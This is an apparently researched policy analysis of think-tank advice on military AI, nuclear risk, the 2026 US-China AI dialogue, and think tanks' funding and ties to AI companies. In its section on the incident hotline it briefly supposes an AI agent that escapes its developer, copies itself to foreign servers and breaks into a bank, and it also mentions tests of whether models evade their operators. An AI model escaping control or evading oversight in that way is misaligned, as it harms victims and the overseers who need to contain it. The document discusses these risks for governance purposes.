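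This is stronger evidence about entanglement than about AI, because the same missile with ordinary guidance would have left Pakistan just as little time. The adviser also had a reason to make India look reckless. AI matters more for what could happen next, because a government with half a minute to decide has a strong incentive to hand more of the decision to software. Su and colleagues think Pakistan now has that incentive.

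SIPRI relies mostly on official statements, doctrines and other scholars' research, which can show that a pathway is plausible but not how likely it is. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), SIPRI's researchers believed in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026* that AI in nuclear command was limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. In September 2025, SIPRI ran three escalation scenarios in Stockholm with diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Chernavskikh and Palayer had called for such scenarios because researchers did not yet know whether AI creates new risks or worsens old ones.

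### Hotlines, rules and bans

SIPRI's researchers propose several confidence-building measures (steps that reduce suspicion between rivals without necessarily limiting their weapons) and some stricter rules. Each proposal has a practical difficulty.

| Proposal | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline for AI incidents | Two governments set up a channel for explaining what an AI-enabled system has done | A call takes longer than some crises allow |
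| Notification | A government warns a rival before certain military activities | The warning may reveal what a system can do |
| Rules of conduct | Armed forces agree how to behave during risky encounters, as the US and Soviet navies did in 1972 | Submarines and underwater drones depend on staying hidden |
| National declarations | Each nuclear power publishes its strategy for AI in nuclear forces | Rivals cannot check it |
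| Training standards | Operators compare AI advice with other sources and learn to challenge it | Checking takes time |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | States agree not to build nuclear weapon systems that operate autonomously | It may have to cover any platform that can carry both kinds of warhead |

Ahead of the Trump-Xi summit, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommended that Washington and Beijing add AI-caused emergencies to their crisis communication protocols and exercises. That could lead to an "AI hotline", an idea the American summit team had already raised. The exercises would be useful because officers who have rehearsed such a call are more likely to make one when needed and to believe one they receive.

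Su and colleagues think a hotline could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan, though neither government could have used one in the 30 to 45 seconds that the Pakistani adviser described. It would help more with slower incidents, such as an autonomous vessel straying into foreign waters. For fast missiles, the two governments have to agree on limits beforehand, such as not firing at bases near nuclear command posts.

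The ban on autonomous nuclear weapons is SIPRI's boldest proposal. Su and colleagues present it as an example of a concrete and easily achievable goal, since experts believe that nobody operates such a weapon yet. A weapon is easier to give up before it is built, but the same report discusses Poseidon, a nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle that Russia is allegedly developing. Russia has also argued that talk of governing military AI is premature. Without Russia, the ban would mostly bind countries that had no plans for these weapons.

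Su and colleagues argue more persuasively that pledges of "human control" are not enough. Governments have not specified which steps before a launch decision, such as assessing a threat or choosing targets, also need a person. Some countries without nuclear weapons dislike the principle. Their officials said privately that it might make a human decision to launch seem legitimate, and the United States left the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to support. Su and colleagues want states to define human control separately for each function and to back it with safety standards and testing.

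They recommend discussing AI and nuclear weapons in existing forums, including the international summits on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. They do not think a new forum is realistic while relations between the major powers are so poor.

### Who funds them and how different they are

Some European institutes receive private as well as government funding. SIPRI receives an annual grant from the Swedish government, and the German foreign ministry funded the report by Su and colleagues. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, funded the paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer. Another private body supported Wan's *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026), according to the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 publication of the same title. Wan argued that governments had not thoroughly explored how interactions between land, sea, air, space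 and cyber operations can create nuclear danger. The three papers make compatible arguments, so the source of funding does not seem to have determined SIPRI's position.

The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin advises the German government and parliament and gets its core funding from the Federal Chancellery. It used to coordinate an international panel on regulating autonomous weapons, with support from the German foreign ministry. The French Institute of International Relations (IFRI) in Paris runs a center on the geopolitics of technology and gets much of its income from companies. Chatham House has members as well as government funders. All three institutes receive far less government money than RAND.

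The arms-control tradition distinguishes SIPRI from RUSI more clearly than it distinguishes European institutes from those in Washington. CNAS has also proposed confidence-building measures for military AI, and Chernavskikh and Palayer cite its *Averting AI Armageddon* several times. SIPRI differs more from the Washington institutes in whom it can bring together. Brookings has held long bilateral talks with Chinese experts, whereas SIPRI's Stockholm workshop included people from most of the nuclear powers. In February 2026 SIPRI also held a closed workshop in Beijing on space and strategic stability with a Chinese arms-control association and experts from seven countries.

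Some details in SIPRI's work reflect its European setting. Su and colleagues suggest that governments could grade AI in nuclear systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does for civilian uses. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that NATO complicates escalation because members without nuclear weapons rely on allies to use theirs. But their main cases are in South Asia, Russia, China and the United States, and their argument has little to do with European dependence on foreign technology.

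### Loss of control

SIPRI's 2025 papers are mainly about AI that makes mistakes, that hackers corrupt or that people trust too much. In those cases people still have the authority to stop the system but may not use it. A later SIPRI essay comes closer to loss of control, warning that large numbers of capable, autonomous AI agents working together could have unpredictable results for international security. Lora Saalman, who worked on the October 2025 report, told SIPRI in 2020 that AI by itself was unlikely to trigger nuclear use. The newer concern about interacting agents is consistent with that view but gives AI a larger part in what might go wrong.

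An early CETaS report, based on consultations with more than 50 experts, warned that users could cause unintended harm by using generative AI improperly and by taking excessive risks because they trusted it too much, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*. Chatham House's article on the summit discussed AI errors in a crisis and how people and machines interact. These risks are forms of accident and dependence, and they don't involve a system that resists correction.

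RUSI has published the strongest warning. *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a signed commentary by a former British defense secretary from June 2026, argues that superintelligent AI is a threat comparable to nuclear war and should be prohibited. The author's experience of nuclear policy makes the comparison worth considering, but it is not technical evidence that such a system would escape control. A ban is also hard to reconcile with a program devoted to strategic advantage.

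### The Manchester Compact

Five months later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up the same concern, though he did not propose a ban. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that people might be unable to understand or control the results. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

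- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham acted on a briefing from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Barker (2026) dates the Manchester summit to November 2027 in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, but says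 the timetable could change considerably.

If the institute is right that nobody can prove safety methods will work on stronger models, no developer can yet show that it meets the first guardrail's standard for those models. Burnham did not say in the announcement whether such a developer would have to stop. Governments can all endorse the principle that humans must always keep control while disagreeing about which decisions need a person and what that person must be able to do. Su and colleagues found the same weakness in nuclear pledges.

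RUSI, Chatham House and CETaS do not appear to have responded publicly in the first five days, which is a short time for institutes that mostly publish long research. Some of their earlier work is relevant, though. Knack and her colleagues described a limited supply of assurance services, which would make the third guardrail difficult to carry out because independent checks need enough qualified people. The former defense secretary's article implies that guardrails would be too weak for superintelligence.

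A compact on extreme AI risk would be worth little without the United States and China. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argued in August that the two could cooperate out of self-interest. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), which states that the views are his own, lists loss of control over autonomous systems alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and military escalation. Greminger reasoned that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, so a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even rivals to negotiate. He backed the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, a light framework with common definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and arrangements for a joint response.

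Greminger's precedents include agreements on the ozone layer, nuclear proliferation and, more recently, cybercrime and the oceans. They show that hostile governments can cooperate, but the ozone case was easier because industry could replace the harmful chemicals and no great power saw them as the key to future dominance. Fear of catastrophe can also turn rivals against each other, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected it to lead governments to sabotage each other's AI projects. Greminger's approach would work only if each government could verify that the other was keeping to the minimum safeguards, and a light framework may not make that possible.

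## Advice on the 2026 US-China talks about AI

The United States and China opened official talks on AI in 2026, with far more modest aims than those of Greminger's compact. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. Afterward Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments. By then, think tanks had been arguing for a year about how much such talks could achieve.

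### What the talks produced

Both governments assigned the AI talks to economic officials, who discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September while preparing for Xi's visit to Washington, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the latest round of trade consultations had included a first dialogue on AI, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

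By the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gives "in November 2026". The White House also called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump dislikes the word AI and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

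On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

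Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would go well beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and later said it covered the launch of a "major military operation". A ship's defense system that fired on an approaching aircraft by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

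BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI rules at the same meeting, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the talks next cover developers' duties before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

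### What the institutes advised

The case against relying on talks came first, in *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS 2025), an April 2025 report by Bill Drexel. Drexel argued that many of the most pressing AI problems require the two countries to cooperate, but that China's "diplomatic intransigence" makes this unlikely. Drexel wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as possible, because he expected rivals of nearly equal strength to race to the bottom on standards for war, genetic engineering and catastrophic risk. He still favored more diplomacy on military and nuclear AI and, "more discreetly", on AI safety.

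Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, was more hopeful just before the Beijing summit. Since people anywhere can misuse a model built in either country, he wanted the two governments to compare ways of testing for extreme risks. His Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, called a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did.

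At Brookings, Ryan Hass interviewed Kyle Chan before the same summit. Their *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* set out three steps: non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) described a scenario in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and advised policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of choosing one.

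The Center for American Progress, a progressive institute that works on domestic and foreign policy, asked for the most. Its *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to discuss in September both loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development.

| | Chinese incentives | Verification | The American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, April 2025 | China resists diplomacy and has a "disaster-prone" approach to AI | Hardly arises, since agreement is unlikely | Near parity is dangerous |
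| Singer, Carnegie | China is starting to take extreme risks seriously | Not needed to compare methods | Chinese models will soon have similar abilities |
| Hass and Chan, Brookings | China also wants to stop terrorists and criminals | Not needed for non-binding steps | The United States is ahead and should help shape the rules |
| CNAS, August 2026 | Mixed, with AGI rising on Beijing's agenda | The United States should track inputs to AGI | AGI would not bring dominance automatically |
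| Center for American Progress | The party fears chaos that could threaten its rule | A working group would explore joint testing | Competition uses up the time that safety needs |

### Whether China has its own reasons to act

Drexel and Singer disagree mainly about Chinese incentives. If Chinese leaders do not care about extreme risks, comparing tests with them will achieve little, and a wide American lead looks like the better protection. If they fear those risks for their own reasons, talks can help even without trust. The size of the lead is a smaller part of the dispute, because Singer also rejected any "chips for safety" deal that would loosen export controls.

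The failed Geneva meeting of 2024 supports Drexel's argument. According to Singer, the Chinese delegation came hoping to get export controls lifted. Singer thought China had since changed, and pointed to Shanghai AI Lab, which has built its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese scientists look for the same dangers as American ones, but weaker evidence about the officials who let Zhipu publish the weights of GLM-5.3 despite the model's hacking capabilities.

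State media gave a clearer sign of official thinking after the September summit. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to someone involved in the negotiations. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (玉渊谭天) proposed that the two countries first define which model behaviors count as serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Bessent had also wanted a common understanding of risks such as agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (星島日報, 2026). These statements count against the idea that China refuses to discuss loss of control, although a commentary does not commit Beijing to anything.

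The Center for American Progress argued that the Communist Party might be sincere because an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. The party probably worries more about a reckless American lab than about Chinese labs it believes it controls. This is plausible, but it gives Beijing a reason to want American restraint and information about American labs, and little reason to slow its own companies.

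A post from the state broadcaster before the September talks fits that reading. The broadcaster demanded that Washington show its rules worked on American companies before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress considered this condition mostly met, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from 2028. That seems generous, since the audits are more than a year away and Beijing can't judge the federal government's framework for reviewing new models, which is secret.

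American incentives raise doubts too. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two governments also disagree about who else should take part. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Trump opposes global rules.

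Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations increases the temptation to bargain. Sheehan warned that a country that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly, and advised walking away if Chinese officials wanted only to bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted chips kept out of the talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who thought even tighter export controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. There is now some evidence for this. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and discussed AI. But one friendly summit does not show that Chinese experts will be as open in technical meetings.

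### What can work without verification

Sheehan accepted that officials can claim to take a danger seriously and then do nothing about it, but argued that a dialogue still reveals how well the other side understands the problem. If Chinese officials say they test whether models can evade their operators, American experts could ask what the tests involve, what result would stop a release and who would make that decision. Unlike people who had built such tests, people reading from a script probably could not answer in detail. Even good answers would not guarantee that a company acts on the results.

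Former US officials also valued the talks for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China would presumably learn about the United States in the same way, so it is important to decide in advance what to share.

Sheehan proposed weighing how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves the model's abilities. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure those percentages beforehand. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains models to give answers people prefer, and it made chatbots both safer and much more useful. The same problem affects the Center for American Progress's proposal that both countries publish their latest research on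 alignment and control. The center thought the United States might gain from publishing some of its research even if China published none, because Chinese developers could use it in the open models they release.

The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy when it gave the Soviet Union technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that earlier engagement with the Soviets had helped, and that its absence impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. This supports starting talks before a crisis. However, RAND warned that AI safety technology often has other uses, whereas a better lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

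Singer and Chan differ on how much detail to share. Singer would let experts discuss how to organize red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, but not how they get models to disclose sensitive data. Chan would share examples of prompts and outputs from attempted misuse. Chan's approach would help companies recognize the same online fraud trick elsewhere, but Singer's limit is safer for biology, because a prompt that got one model to help with a pathogen might work on another.

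A hotline needs less disclosure, and Brookings and the Center for American Progress both proposed one before the governments agreed to create their channel. The channel's value will depend on rules the governments have not published. For example, an AI agent might escape from a Chinese company, copy itself to servers in Singapore and start breaking into an American bank. A warning from Beijing would help the bank if it arrived within hours and described the agent's methods. But the company might hide the escape from its own government, and Beijing might not want to reveal how a Chinese system breaks into networks. Washington would also have to decide whether the warning was honest or a cover for a deliberate attack. Reporting deadlines like those Yuyuan Tantian suggested could reduce delay between the governments, but they would not make a company tell its own government about an escape.

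To slow AI development, each country would need to know that the other was slowing down too. Bessent said in early September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress replied that the countries need only understand the danger, not trust each other. It cited a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development.

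A slowdown, like Greminger's compact, would need verification, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to cheat first. Anthropic, which endorsed the letter, asked for a "verifiable" mechanism. The Center for American Progress left the details to a working group of officials, scientists and companies, which could study a Chinese suggestion for joint testing. That is a reasonable start, but Bessent's objection will stand until the group finds a way to check what happens inside each country's labs.

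### How much a lead protects

Drexel's advice depends on the United States being able to widen its lead, and on a wider lead helping against the dangers in question. The lead in chips looks large, and Bessent described China as "probably many years behind". The lead in models is much smaller. In May, Singer expected that Chinese models would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and GLM-5.3 has since made that forecast look reasonable. US officials also accuse Chinese labs of copying American models through distillation. If they are right, China gains part of each American advance, and the lead in models will be hard to widen.

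A lead also does little to stop criminals and terrorists. Chan's common guidelines have a similar gap because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, users can modify an open model without its developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover how to secure such models, but they would not press China to restrict them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. They are probably right about Beijing's reaction, but their approach would leave open one of the easiest routes to the misuse the talks are meant to prevent.

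*Superpowers and AGI* treats a lead in AI as less important than Drexel did, because a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power. The report recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping China develop AI and open a diplomatic channel that covers AGI. It also recommends running an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Rivals can plan against each other and still keep a hotline, as Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. But Chinese officials can read the report, and its proposal to steal their technology gives them reason to suspect that American questions about safety are attempts to spy.

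## Former officials, donors and ties to AI companies

Many of the people who advised Washington on its talks with Beijing had worked in government, and some analysts now also have ties to AI companies. These connections give them knowledge that outsiders lack, but can also make them reluctant to criticize a former colleague, a future employer or a donor.

### Why institutes hire former officials

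Former officials who have written export rules know which departments must agree to them, what the departments' lawyers will object to and how long the process will take, which keeps their recommendations practical. They also have friends in office who will take their calls. In return, institutes offer a salary and a platform to people whose party has lost the White House, until another election lets them return to government.

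One drawback is that former officials often assess policies they helped create. Paul Scharre played a leading role in the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems before he joined CNAS, according to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026). When the Pentagon later revised its directive on autonomous weapons, he wrote CNAS's guide to the new version. Few people could have explained it better, but a reader who doubts that the Pentagon should build such weapons at all would want a second opinion.

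Analysts who hope to return to government have more reason to be cautious than those who have retired. Their caution is hard to detect because an analyst can choose a safer topic.

The table covers senior people who work on or oversee AI at four institutes. They include Adam Segal, who leads digital policy work at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), according to CFR's *Transition 2025 Series*. Short biographies leave out some jobs, so a person marked "none listed" may still have had one.

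| Institute | Person | Past government posts | Ties to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Richard Fontaine, chief executive | National Security Council, State Department, Congress, Defense Policy Board | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| CNAS | Paul Scharre, executive vice president | Pentagon | None listed |
| CNAS | Jack Shanahan, adjunct senior fellow | Air Force general, first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | None listed |
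| CSIS | Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center | White House, Federal Communications Commission, House of Representatives | Formerly at OpenAI and Google |
| Carnegie | Dan Baer, senior vice president | State Department, ambassador to the OSCE, a European security body | None listed |
| Carnegie | Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, co-directors of the China AI Initiative | None listed | None listed |
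| CFR | Adam Segal, director of digital and cyberspace policy | State Department | None listed |

Carnegie's two co-directors are the exception, since a former post in Washington is less useful for fieldwork in China.

### Three careers

Michael Horowitz was an adjunct fellow at CNAS when he and Scharre wrote *AI and International Stability*, the paper on confidence-building measures. He joined the Pentagon in 2022, where his office revised the directive on autonomous weapons and worked on the 2023 American declaration on military AI. The declaration resembles the kind of measure he and Scharre had proposed, and Horowitz probably brought the idea into government himself. He later became a fellow at CFR.

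Tarun Chhabra worked on China at Brookings before joining Biden's National Security Council, where he coordinated technology policy. By July 2025 he was head of national security at Anthropic and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). An audience that knows him only as a Hoover fellow might not realize that his employer has a stake in what he says.

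Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, made the fastest move from a think tank to an AI company. He was president of Carnegie when he joined Anthropic's trust, which helps oversee the company, on 21 January 2026, and he planned to leave Carnegie for Stanford in July, according to Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported that the company named him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August, less than seven months after he joined the trust. His appointment means that a trustee can have the prospect of a job at the company, though it is not evidence that he favored Anthropic while at Carnegie.

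AI companies now compete with think tanks for former officials. In August 2025, Anthropic formed an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior officials from defense, intelligence and other fields. It wanted their help finding national-security uses for its models and building partnerships with government (Anthropic, 2025).

### What the donor lists reveal

The Quincy Institute's tracker is the best attempt to compare think tanks' funding. Quincy's researchers collect donor lists and annual reports and add up gifts from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. When a think tank reports a gift only as a range, they count the lowest figure. By this method, foreign governments gave 50 leading think tanks more than $110 million from 2019 to 2023, and Pentagon contractors gave at least $34.7 million. The Atlantic Council received $10.2 million of the contractors'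 money, CNAS $6.6 million and CSIS $4.1 million.

Counting only the bottom of each range can greatly understate donations. For example, a government that gave CSIS $2 million would count for only $250,000, the bottom of its open-ended top bracket. The totals also don't separate money for a particular AI project from general support.

The tracker also omits foundations and most technology companies, which is the larger problem for AI. Finding out what Google or Nvidia gives means searching each institute's own donor list, if it publishes one. Google's charitable arm and Amazon each gave Brookings at least $500,000. Those gifts could pay for several researchers but are a small part of the Brookings budget.

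Foundations may matter more to AI programs than companies do. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously and funds work on it. It supports CNAS's AI project and RAND, to which it gave more than $15 million in 2023. Foundations and think tanks also share leaders. When Cuéllar joined the trust, he was running Carnegie and chairing the board of the Hewlett Foundation, one of Brookings' larger donors.

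### The AI fellows of 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in policy jobs. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes. They also feared that the fellows would support licensing rules that only large developers could afford. Open Philanthropy had given money to one large developer, OpenAI, in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested early in another, Anthropic.

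Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows served an agenda. Horizon said its purpose was to bring expertise into government, which had too little of it.

The denial may well be accurate without answering the critics, because a program can favor one view without anyone telling the fellows what to think if most applicants already hold that view. But Congress has few technologists, and the alternative is probably advice from company lobbyists, whose interests are more direct. Settling the matter would require comparing the bills and hearings the fellows worked on with those handled by similar staff who had other funding.

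### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to counter the pressure that stockholders normally put on a company's directors. The trust has five seats, and people from think tanks have held several of them. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was one of the first trustees, and Fontaine joined in June 2025. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair and a fellow at Brookings, joined in July 2026.

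According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms, and trustees elect their successors. Anthropic has since added that the trustees consult the company when electing successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board. The company must also notify the trustees before taking certain major actions.

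Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. A right to block lets trustees stop a sale of the company rather than just object after being notified.

If Anthropic's managers agreed to let an army use its models without limits and the trustees disapproved, a right to be notified would not let the trustees cancel the contract. They could replace the directors they appoint, and the new board could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The trustees would probably hesitate to go that far, so most of their influence is likely to come through advice.

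The trustees have also had less control over the board in practice than on paper. They control four of the seven seats, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those four was empty in early October 2026. That left three trust appointees among six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than the trust's own directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, though he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion.

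Trustees own no shares in Anthropic. The company pays them only for their time and service (Anthropic, 2026). It did not disclose the amount when it announced Fontaine's or Cuéllar's appointment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pay is a token sum or a large addition to a think-tank salary.

### Fontaine's two roles

Fontaine still runs CNAS, whose work on Chinese models, chips and the Pentagon is relevant to Anthropic's business. The 2026 CNAS paper *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* describes chip production as a binding constraint on adding computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company would gain from policies that kept more chips in the United States.

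Fontaine is barred from owning Anthropic shares, so he does not grow richer when the company does. As a trustee, he also has a formal duty to see that Anthropic balances its investors' interests against the public's, which can mean opposing its managers. Anthropic said his national-security experience would help it with difficult decisions. But a trustee who believes Anthropic is the safest developer may be loyal to it and want it to succeed even without a financial stake.

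Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who became a trustee in October 2026, had stepped down as his faculty's senior adviser on AI less than three weeks before the announcement. In that job he had helped Harvard get access to Anthropic's models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He remained on a faculty committee on generative AI, however.

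Fontaine was still a trustee in October 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). CNAS takes no institutional positions and its researchers sign their own reports, which partly protects him from the charge of bias. Still, a junior researcher at CNAS who plans to criticize Anthropic knows that the head of CNAS helps choose the company's directors.

### When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

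The conflict became real in February 2026. Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to run its models on the government's classified networks in July 2025, according to Fried's Hudson Institute report *Who Governs the Machine?*. The Pentagon accepted the company's ban on using the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Early in 2026, the Pentagon asked to use them for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused.

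On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) noted that both men announced this on social media without citing any legal authority. Quartz (2026) reported that formal letters dated 3 March made Anthropic the first American company to receive the label, under laws Congress wrote to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. Contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's model Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

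Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the designation, calling it "spectacular overreach". But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it, giving more weight to the government's need to choose its suppliers during a war. By mid-2026 Anthropic was still excluded from new Pentagon contracts but continued to serve other agencies.

CNAS staff discussed the dispute in public at least four times in about two weeks. Shanahan gave an interview to NBC on the day of Trump's order, and Scharre spoke to NPR and on a CNAS podcast. On 10 March both men spoke on a CNAS panel, which Broadband Breakfast covered in *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). Scharre called the government's response "totally inappropriate" and an act of retribution. Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI center,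 thought the country would regret it.

CNAS's introductions to the NBC and NPR interviews, in *The Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026) and *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026), do not mention Fontaine's seat on the trust. Broadband Breakfast's account of the panel doesn't mention it either, though someone may have raised it there. Anthropic had publicly announced the seat eight months earlier. But a listener who heard an expert from an independent institute defend a company would have wanted to know that the institute's head was one of the company's trustees, and one sentence would have been enough to disclose it.

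Cuéllar was still president of Carnegie at the time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* reproduces an open letter against the Pentagon's action that Steve Feldstein, a senior fellow at Carnegie, signed. The list of signers marks his Carnegie post with an asterisk, which usually means that the person signed in a private capacity. His entry does not mention Cuéllar's position. This omission is less serious than CNAS's because Feldstein was not speaking at a Carnegie event.

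None of this makes the criticism wrong. Scharre's better argument was that Congress had designed the label for foreign sabotage, and Anthropic is an American company that openly refused a contract term. He also thought the government had contradicted itself, because within a day of calling Anthropic a risk, it went to war with Iran and used the company's tools to plan operations. On the second point, Fried argues that a valuable tool can still create a risk if its supplier might withdraw it in a crisis, and that the risk grows as an army depends more on the tool. This supports finding another supplier, but it doesn't explain why every civilian agency had to stop using Claude.

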